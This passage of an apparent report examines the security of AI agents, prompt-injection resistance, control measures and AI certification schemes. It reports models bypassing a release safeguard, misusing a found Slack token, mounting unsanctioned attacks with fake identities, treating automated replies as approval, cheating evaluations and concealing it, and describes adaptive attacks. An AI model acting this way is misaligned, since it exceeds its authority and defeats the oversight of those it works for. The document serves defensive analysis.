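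Gray Swan does business with companies it assesses. Anthropic uses its attack tool, and Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and Nvidia's poor result makes favouritism towards Nvidia unlikely. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

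Later models appear to have done better than the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although the tests differed. But the pattern from that study has recurred. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces many requests for human approval with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Johann Rehberger, who found most of the eleven product attacks discussed earlier, then designed an attack for this system. It worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

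Rehberger is an expert who went looking for one weakness in Claude Code and found it, so his figure doesn't show that most attacks on it succeed. The 720 clean runs did not reveal that weakness because they covered only the scenarios the testers had thought of.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate in one of Anthropic's earlier tests as a meaningful risk.

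Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the developer reduces *p* to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, but with 1,000 attempts it is back to about 63%.

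Real attempts to manipulate a model are not independent of each other, and the published results show how much this matters. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
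| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula overestimates attackers' success every time, most likely because the average combines easy targets with very hard ones. If attackers can exploit a weakness at one company in 10% of attempts and nine other companies are immune, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each company, the attackers have almost certainly broken into the weak one and none of the others, so they have breached 10% of the companies instead of the 63% the formula predicts.

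This is good news for the average company but not for the weak one, whose true risk per attempt is ten times the published figure. The weak company also has no easy way to find out that its risk is higher.

The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from failure, because it treats the success rate *p* as fixed when it actually rises from one attempt to the next. Against SecAlign, the success rate went from 2% to 96% once the attackers adapted. An email that fools the manufacturer's assistant may well also fool every other assistant built in a similar way on the same model, so one such email could harm many companies at once.

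Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be noticed, but this applies mainly to someone who keeps attacking the same company. A criminal who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies gives each company very little to notice, and at a success rate of 0.2% could expect about 20 successes.

### Is a low success rate enough?

Developers can fairly say that their progress, though incomplete, matters. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), was more excited by Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection than by its scores on other tests, and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

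Attacks take more effort when their success rate is lower. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 1/*p* attempts to succeed once, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. On the IPI figures for a single attempt, that is about 32 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and 500 for Opus 5. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, but making 500 convincing invoices takes more effort, and the finance department might become suspicious.

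Training also protects every customer, including those who configure nothing, and IBM's survey suggests that many companies neglect even basic measures. Similarly, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch, according to iAfrica, that companies hosting open-weight models themselves want to know a model has reasonable alignment by default.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that they should not be the only security boundary, for two reasons. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model can misunderstand what its user has authorised. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, and even one that always gives the same answer to the same text may do something forbidden when an attacker changes the text slightly.

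Every defence sometimes fails, not only alignment. Monitors have bugs, administrators write bad rules, and OpenAI's isolation failed badly in July. The better argument against relying on alignment is that an administrator can check a rule in advance, whereas nobody can read a model's weights and see how it will respond to next month's attack. The average result on last month's attacks doesn't limit the damage an attack could do either. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a similar view in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). He considers it impossible to prevent attacks in the general case, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases.

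How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure could do. For an agent that summarises public news and can't send anything, a 0.2% attack success rate is probably good enough without further controls. The accounts-payable assistant can leak a signed contract, which no later improvement in the model would undo. If 100 malicious emails arrived in a year and each had an independent 0.2% chance of working, the manufacturer would face an 18% chance of at least one success. Few finance directors would accept that risk when a simple restriction on outgoing email could prevent the leak. But the restriction wouldn't stop an attacker from persuading the assistant to enter an inflated amount for a real supplier, so the model's resistance to manipulation would still matter.

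## What harm can an agent do with access it is allowed to have?

An agent can cost an organisation money or damage its records without exceeding its permissions, and the strongest argument for alignment starts from this fact. Access rules determine who may do what to which data, but not whether a permitted action is wise or whether the agent reports it truthfully.

### A payment that breaks no rule

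Suppose the manufacturer has installed all the controls described earlier and nobody is attacking it. An equipment supplier sends a $90,000 invoice from its registered address. The assistant opens the contract and finds that the price matches. But under the contract, payment is due only after a new machine passes an acceptance test, and the machine hasn't arrived. The assistant misses this clause, or reads it and carries on because the finance department wants the backlog cleared by Friday. It prepares the payment and records that the invoice complies with the contract. The clerk sees a familiar supplier and a plausible amount and releases the money, and a month later the supplier goes bankrupt.

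The reference monitor had no grounds to block any of this, because the assistant is permitted to read that contract and prepare payments to the account on record. If the assistant did notice the clause, its note was also dishonest, but permissions don't control whether a note is honest.

The manufacturer could add a rule about acceptance tests, but the next loss might come from an invoice the supplier has sent twice under different numbers. To refuse every bad payment, an administrator would need a rule that separates good payments from bad ones, and anyone who could write that rule would have little need for a model. Organisations want agents largely for decisions they can't reduce to rules, and the outcome of those decisions depends on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar claim about large-scale deployment. It describes the model's underlying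 alignment as the main way to reduce this kind of harm and says "there is no substitute for this".

The argument is sound, but it shows only that rules cannot prevent every harmful action, not how much they can limit the harm. It also gives no reason to think that developers can train good judgement, so evidence for that has to come from tests.

### How often models misbehave without an attacker

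OpenAI's computer-use test had models work in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software. The designers deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

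| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

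Without a confirmation policy, the rate of misaligned outcomes falls from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, and these are the widely quoted figures. With the policy, a written instruction to ask first, the rate falls from 8.0% to 3.0%, which is still a large drop. The policy removed more than half of Sol's misaligned outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. The 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions matters most to anyone who handles payments. It comes from tasks designed to provoke failures, so the rate for routine invoices should be much lower.

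A second exercise was closer to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had both models redo the final step in a simulation. A monitoring model then looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, which for Astra is about once in 1,600 tasks.

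Some of the flagged cases show what an agent can do with working access. A user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked through a running service's settings, found its secret token, which Slack would accept as valid, and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Another user wanted an urgent change released from an unreviewed branch of code. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

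The monitor judged the models by reading their chains of thought. Astra's are harder to monitor than Sol's, so the true improvement could be smaller than the measured drop from 73 to 34.

### Why Astra did better in one test and worse in another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the same two models and found the opposite trend. It used a simulation to check for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the models to carry one out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, Astra in 29.2%, and an older model, GPT-5.5, in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews in comments.

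AISI gave each model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks. Other language models generated the response to every tool call, so no real system was at risk.

Several differences between the tests help explain the results. OpenAI's office tasks always offered a safe way to succeed, whereas AISI's challenge put the model under pressure to find a shortcut. AISI's headline figure also counts only completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is a far better hacker than Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated company network, while Astra solved every run it finished. Skill is probably only part of the explanation,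 because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the results that AISI contributed to the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Neither the system card nor Help Net Security explains why the 12% differs from the 29.2%. Astra often considered the scope of the task in its reasoning and went ahead anyway, so overlooking the limits doesn't fully explain the attacks.

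Astra also asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is valuable when somebody answers, but if the manufacturer's clerk is on holiday, the assistant could treat an out-of-office message as permission to proceed. Software should therefore hold the action until a named person approves it.

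Astra behaved well in OpenAI's own hacking test as well as in office tasks. The test had extremely hard problems and a tempting target planted outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on copies of it, though Astra's training does penalise cheating in general. Astra's good behaviour evidently carried over to OpenAI's planted target, but much less well to AISI's simulated internet.

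A model may act differently when it suspects a test, which weakens both sets of results. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the 29.2% figure is little guide to how it would act on real systems. The same doubt applies to its good results. In the Codex exercise, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring provided that models state their suspicions in their reasoning.

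Real events prompted the simulation. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks with live internet access, and some agents took unsanctioned actions outside those networks. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled classifiers. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's explanation is that the agent persistently pursued its objective. These accounts are compatible, because either a closed network or a model with better judgement would have prevented the harm.

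### Rules the model has never seen

Even a model with excellent judgement can break a rule it doesn't know about. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers are in dispute with a supplier and have told the purchasing department to withhold all payments. If nobody has told the assistant, it will pay the supplier's next invoice. One of the manufacturer's own controls, starting a fresh session for every email, makes this more likely because the assistant can't connect an invoice with a warning that arrived an hour earlier.

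*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes "context-fragmented violations", in which each action looks acceptable to the agent that takes it, but the sequence breaks one of the organisation's rules. In the paper's main example, a research agent logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent receives the log and mentions the Titan improvement in an email to customers, not knowing that the name is confidential.

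They also argue that no check based only on what the marketing agent knows can solve this reliably. In a hypothetical second company where Titan is already public, the marketing agent sees exactly the same log. Any check that relies on what the agent sees must therefore give the same answer in both companies, and it will be wrong in one of them. The agent could refuse or ask in both cases, but then it would also hold up harmless emails.

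Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, tested eight models on 200 simulated workflows they had written, involving 17 agents in seven departments. In 160 of the workflows, completing the task would break a rule, and the other 40 were legitimate. Each agent had only its own department's data policies, and its tools returned no information about policy. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule in 13.8% of the 160 cases, GPT-5.4 in 83.8% and GPT-5.4-mini in 97.5%.

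Wu and Gong's results only partly support their conclusion that the violations come from missing context and that better models won't prevent them. All eight models had the same gaps in their knowledge, yet their violation rates ranged from 14% to 98%, so a model's caution evidently matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 also served as a judge that reviewed single actions without seeing other departments' information. It caught 74% of the violations and raised no false alarms, so many cases must have looked suspicious even without knowledge of the rule. However, it caught none of the violations in which an agent combined harmless facts to infer a secret, and missing context probably was decisive in those cases.

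The proposed remedy is a form of information-flow control. Software beside each agent labels outgoing data with a pointer to its source. Before another agent uses the data, that agent's software checks with the source department whether the use is allowed and receives only a yes or no. The marketing agent would learn that it can't send the email, but not why. With this system in place, violations fell to between 3.1% and 6.2% for all eight models.

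Wu and Gong's accuracy figures imply that the system wrongly blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate cases, a drawback they don't emphasise. They designed those cases to resemble violations, so the system would block a smaller share of ordinary work. It can also enforce a rule only if somebody has written it in a form that software can check, so it would miss an instruction that the lawyers gave purchasing by phone.

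### Typed action contracts

A deployer can also limit what an agent can request by using typed action contracts. Each contract is written into the business application and defines one operation the agent may request, including the information it needs, the checks that information must pass and the permission the user must have. The model chooses an operation and fills in the details, and the application checks and executes it.

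*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested safeguards for an AI agent in an application for managing clients, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agent ran 25 scenarios with a permission filter, validation checks and a confirmation step, then repeated them with all three switched off. It completed 23 tasks with no unsafe actions when the safeguards were on, and 17 tasks with two unsafe actions when they were off.

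In both unsafe actions, the agent did something permitted to the wrong record. In one scenario, the user asked it to "update John's phone number" when there were three clients called John. The request was valid and the user was entitled to edit all three records, so the application's ordinary security would not block a change to the wrong one. The full system listed the three Johns and asked which one the user meant. It asked for clarification in three of four ambiguous scenarios, compared with one of four without the extra checks.

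The checks also made the agent more useful. When a request lacked an email address, the full system named the missing field, and the model asked the user for it. Without the checks, the model received a generic error and guessed until something worked.

This is a small study of the designers' own system, with one application and one attempt per scenario. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real work, zero unsafe actions in 25 attempts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 11%. Some protections don't depend on such statistics, because the model can't use an operation that the application never offers it, provided the code is correct.

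To prevent the early payment, the manufacturer could add a required field for the date on which the machine passed its test. The software would need to read that date from a record that only the factory can edit, because a careless or dishonest assistant could make one up if it filled in the field itself. The payment would then wait until the factory had entered the date.

### Spending limits and reversible actions

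A spending limit caps the loss from bad payments but does not identify them. If the assistant can commit at most *D* dollars a day and a mistake takes *t* days to discover, the most it can lose is *D* × *t*. With a limit of $50,000 a day and a review at the end of each month, after about 20 working days, the maximum loss is $1 million. Checking the accounts weekly reduces that to $250,000 without changing the limit.

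A limit on single payments is easier to get around. If anything above $25,000 needs a manager's signature, the assistant could turn the $90,000 invoice into four payments of $22,500. Astra's edit to the release script suggests that an agent could do this without malice, just to finish the job. The software should therefore add up everything owed to the same supplier over a longer period.

Delays and saved copies can make some actions reversible. The manufacturer could hold each prepared payment for three days, keep the old value whenever the assistant edits a record, and have the assistant save outgoing emails as drafts. This helps only if someone discovers the problem in time. Three days would be enough to catch an invoice that a supplier has sent twice, but the trouble with the machine went unnoticed for a month. An email containing a contract can't be recalled once it is sent, so it needs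 a check beforehand.

### How carefully do people review an agent's requests?

Organisations usually require a second person to approve payments that are too large or unusual for the rules. The value of this check depends on how often that person spots a bad request, and there is little evidence on this.

In Sohail and Haider's study, the confirmation step paused all six workflows that triggered it until a person responded. This shows that the software works, but not whether a busy employee would notice a mistake in the plan. People had to step in on 8 of the 25 tasks. At that rate, a finance department processing 300 invoices a month would face 96 interruptions a month, though the real number would probably be lower because the scenarios included unusually many difficult cases.

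Wu and Gong assert that human oversight fails at scale because agents exchange more messages than people can read, but they don't measure this. They did ask 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers to assess 50 of their system's decisions: 30 correct blocks, 10 correct approvals and 10 ambiguous cases. The participants strongly agreed with the clear-cut decisions, giving average scores of 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. But the sample included no clear mistakes, so these scores can't distinguish careful reviewers from people who would agree with everything.

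The manufacturer could get better evidence by secretly adding a few known bad payments to the clerk's daily list and counting how many the clerk stops. If the assistant gets 1% of 300 monthly payments wrong and the clerk catches half of those, one or two bad payments would still go out each month. The clerk's catch rate might also fall as the assistant improves, because when mistakes are rarer, it is more tempting to approve payments without checking them.

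Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked. An approval screen that shows the agent's own summary would therefore be least reliable when the agent is concealing something.

Even a very careful clerk would have missed that the machine hadn't been delivered, because the release screen doesn't show whether goods have arrived. A second finance clerk looking at the same screen would have missed it too. The manufacturer would do better to ask the factory manager who ordered the machine, who would know at once that it hadn't arrived.

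## What does certification examine, and does it make deployed systems safer?

Most AI certification examines either a company's procedures or a model before its release. Very little of it covers the finished system that an organisation runs, and no scheme has a long enough record to show whether it prevents harm. The closest evidence comes from certification of ordinary IT security, where checking a few basic precautions seems to help, but lengthy product testing has missed serious flaws.

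### What each scheme covers

As of December 2026, these schemes have the clearest rules about who assesses what:

| Scheme | What it examines | Who assesses | How often | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | A product in a listed use | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | Before sale and after any substantial change | The provider may not sell it; regulators can fine the provider or order a recall |
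| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model and its developer's compliance | The European Commission | When the Commission decides to investigate | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the EU market |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Yearly visits, with a full reassessment every three years | The organisation must correct the fault or may lose its certificate |
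| White House accord | A developer's internal controls | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the developer | No set interval | A board committee makes sure the company fixes the fault |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to examining a deployed product. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Anyone who sells an AI system for one of these uses must manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. Before the sale, they must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check against those requirements.

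For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration. That is first-party attestation, so it doesn't count as certification. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, along with products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. The certificates these bodies issue can last four or five years.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they probably won't cover the accounts-payable assistant, because paying suppliers' invoices isn't one of the listed uses.

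The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so if it has taken no action against a model, that may only mean it hasn't examined it. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) puts the enforcement team at 36 people.

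ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it governs its AI. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to deal with them and justifies leaving out any control the standard lists. An auditor then reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation follows its own system.

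The manufacturer could earn this certificate while its assistant had permission to forward contracts to strangers. A good auditor would ask whether anyone had assessed and accepted that risk, but wouldn't normally test the assistant by sending it a hostile email.

### American laws and the White House accord

California is trying to create competent assessors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks. It does not itself oblige developers to hire them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors, with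 rules on their independence, records and how they report results. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

In effect, the two laws certify the organisations that certify models. Neither yet sets a standard that a model has to meet.

Illinois's SB 315 covers what developers disclose. An earlier California law, SB 53, already required the largest developers to publish their safety practices, and OpenAI describes the Illinois law as adding independent verification of key disclosures. Such verification can show that a developer does what it claims, but not whether its practices are good enough, so a developer that accurately describes a weak safety programme could still pass.

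The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same gap. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings.

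Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Each company decides what its own controls are intended to do, so a developer with undemanding controls would do well if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The companies have, however, promised to meet and agree on standards. If they do, and auditors measure every company against them, the third layer could become real certification.

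The federal government also reviews frontier models under a confidential, voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish the framework. There may be good security reasons for hiding individual test questions, but when the criteria are secret too, a buyer learns very little from hearing that a model has been reviewed.

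### What OpenAI wants Congress to require

None of these American measures makes a developer pass an outside test before it releases a model. OpenAI now says that voluntary commitments are not enough. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, set out the company's position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wants Congress to adopt common testing and independent assessment, stronger cyber security, incident reporting and shared ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. The rules would depend on what a model can do and would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier.

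He also wants developers to monitor their models for misalignment. If a model breaches another organisation's security during development or testing and gets into protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. The Hugging Face incident is an example of such a breach.

The independent assessments could amount to certification, while monitoring and incident reporting, though useful, could not. OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal law, as quoted by longform.social, would have large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with safety requirements. If the auditor issued a formal statement of compliance, it would certify the developer but not any particular product.

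The Next Web also lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among OpenAI's demands. In his post, Lehane describes a test that OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model before using it more widely inside the company. He doesn't plainly ask Congress to impose the test on everyone.

Much of the scheme is still missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the blueprint gives the most detail on preemption (federal law overriding state law) and much less on how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. This emphasis worries the Institute because everything else depends on the measurements. If Congress overrode state laws first and it then took years to put assessors in place, there could be less outside scrutiny in the meantime than there is now.

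NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that other critics, who are close to the White House, think the big developers want rules that protect their dominance. The Next Web argues that OpenAI already does everything on its list, so the rules would cost it little, while a smaller company would have to build a new department. Lehane responds that anyone far from the frontier would be exempt. The exemption protects start-ups, but it doesn't help a medium-sized company that is about to catch up, which is the rival OpenAI has most reason to fear.

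### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls it an early outline of legislation and names five principles. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and governments. He says a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that development must slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

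InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Hot Air (2026), a conservative commentary site that opposes the plan, summarise the details. The last column applies this report's definition of certification.

| Principle | What the law would require | Would it be certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release | Only if an outside auditor has to confirm that the assessment meets set requirements |
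| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block unacceptable ones | Yes, if a model needs a formal pass |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee | No, this is continuing supervision, as with banks |
| A speed limit | Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models | No, this is a rule of conduct |
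| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards | In effect, because the agency would have to find the safeguards adequate |

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people in charge.

Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and says it will try a waiting period of 14 days instead of 60 to 90. It also moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei told readers that no particular security incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

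Unlike the accord, the plan would let a public body say no. It would also leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas, so California's rules for assessors could survive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that an earlier leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Congress has not enacted any of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled, although Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders have supported calls for a bill.

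Even the full plan would leave some of the manufacturer's risks untested. The compulsory tests would concentrate on biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over a model and other threats to national security. A model could pass all of them and still obey instructions written in white text in a supplier's email. Tests for loss of control might reveal some of the tendency to get around obstacles that OpenAI found in Astra, which matters in a finance department. But nobody would test whether the assistant should be able to edit bank details.

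### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for ordinary IT security, in 2014, before anyone certified AI. It covers five basic precautions: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malicious software. To get a certificate, which lasts a year, an organisation fills in a questionnaire and an outside assessor checks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's computers.

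Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, took 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet with easily available tools, and worked out what would happen on networks modelled on those of real small businesses. The five precautions fully or partly dealt with about 99% of the weaknesses.

That is a very good result for such a short list, but the researchers analysed whether the precautions would work if a business applied them properly. They did not count break-ins at certified and uncertified businesses. They also chose unsophisticated attacks, the kind the scheme is meant to stop.

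Insurance claims are a more direct measure of real harm. The UK government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without it. If 50 in every 1,000 uncertified organisations made a claim in a year, about 4 in every 1,000 certified ones would.

Certificates were not assigned at random, so some of the difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that applies. A company that seeks certification may already install its updates and train its staff. If the certificate had no effect, and every certified company was careful and every uncertified one careless, careless companies would have to claim 12.5 times as often as careful ones to produce the 92% figure (1 ÷ 0.08). The two groups are surely more mixed than that, so if the certificate had no effect, the gap between careful and careless companies would have to be even larger.

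So selection alone would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference in claims. But some attacks may never lead to a claim. Many small British organisations automatically receive a modest insurance policy with their certificate, and may forget to claim on a policy they never chose. It seems reasonable to conclude that the scheme helps, but not that certification will cut a company's risk by 92%.

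Even a large effect might not carry over to AI agents. Cyber Essentials covers precautions that experts agree on and an assessor can check. An assessor could also check whether an agent has its own identity, whether it can alter its own logs and where it can send data. But nobody has an equally simple check for whether a model will handle an unusual invoice sensibly.

### What Common Criteria certificates missed

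Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment. A vendor states which security properties its product has, or adopts a standard list for that type of product. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and tests the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The process is slow and expensive, and higher levels of certification require deeper examination.

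Certification still misses security flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that a software library in Infineon chips generated encryption keys that attackers could break, even though products using the chips had Common Criteria certificates at high levels. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

One serious failure doesn't show how certified products do in general. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024) wrote software to analyse tens of thousands of certification documents and match certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities. They found that products certified against some security requirements tended to have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, so the content of a certificate seems to matter.

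This is a correlation among certified products. Without a group of similar uncertified products for comparison, it can't show that certification made any of them safer. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look, so a product with few may be secure or may have had little scrutiny. Researchers can download a popular operating system, whereas studying a smart card takes special equipment.

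The two schemes are hard to compare because one certifies organisations and the other, Common Criteria, certifies products. Common Criteria is probably the better guide to certifying a model, because both involve examining a complicated product for flaws that nobody has described yet. This is a reason to expect only modest results from model certification.

### Certifying the model doesn't secure the deployment

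The manufacturer could buy a model that has passed every test in Amodei's plan and connect it to a service account that can change bank details. The certificate would not cover the service account. It may even do harm if the finance director takes it as a reason not to check the account's permissions.

The same model can also be far easier to attack in one set-up than in another, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent with and without safeguards show. An assessor who tested only one of those set-ups would have badly misjudged the other.

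Supporters of certification can reply that the buyer has no better source of information. The manufacturer cannot inspect a developer's training data, see the results of unpublished tests or pay experts to attack six candidate models. An independent assessment lets thousands of buyers share the cost of this work. Without one, they must rely on the developer's own figures.

This is a good reason to certify models as long as buyers understand what they are getting. A certificate that covered the finished assistant, including its permissions and the software around the model, would be more valuable for safety in use. No scheme described above requires one for an accounts-payable agent. The manufacturer could commission an assessment privately or, as Gartner's Lauren Kornutick advises in TechTarget, require one when it buys. But for a system that handles a few hundred invoices a month, a full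 assessment might cost more than doing the work by hand. A short checklist modelled on Cyber Essentials would be more realistic.

### Certificates can go out of date

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and was publishing results for Opus 5 by July. At that pace, a yearly audit could miss a generation of models, and a four-year certificate could cover a product whose original model was replaced long ago.

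Common Criteria certificates have always applied to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration. A customer who installs a security update, as they should, may therefore no longer be running the product that the laboratory examined. This problem could be worse with AI. If a full assessment took eight weeks and the developer updated the model every six, each certificate would cover a model that customers had already stopped using.

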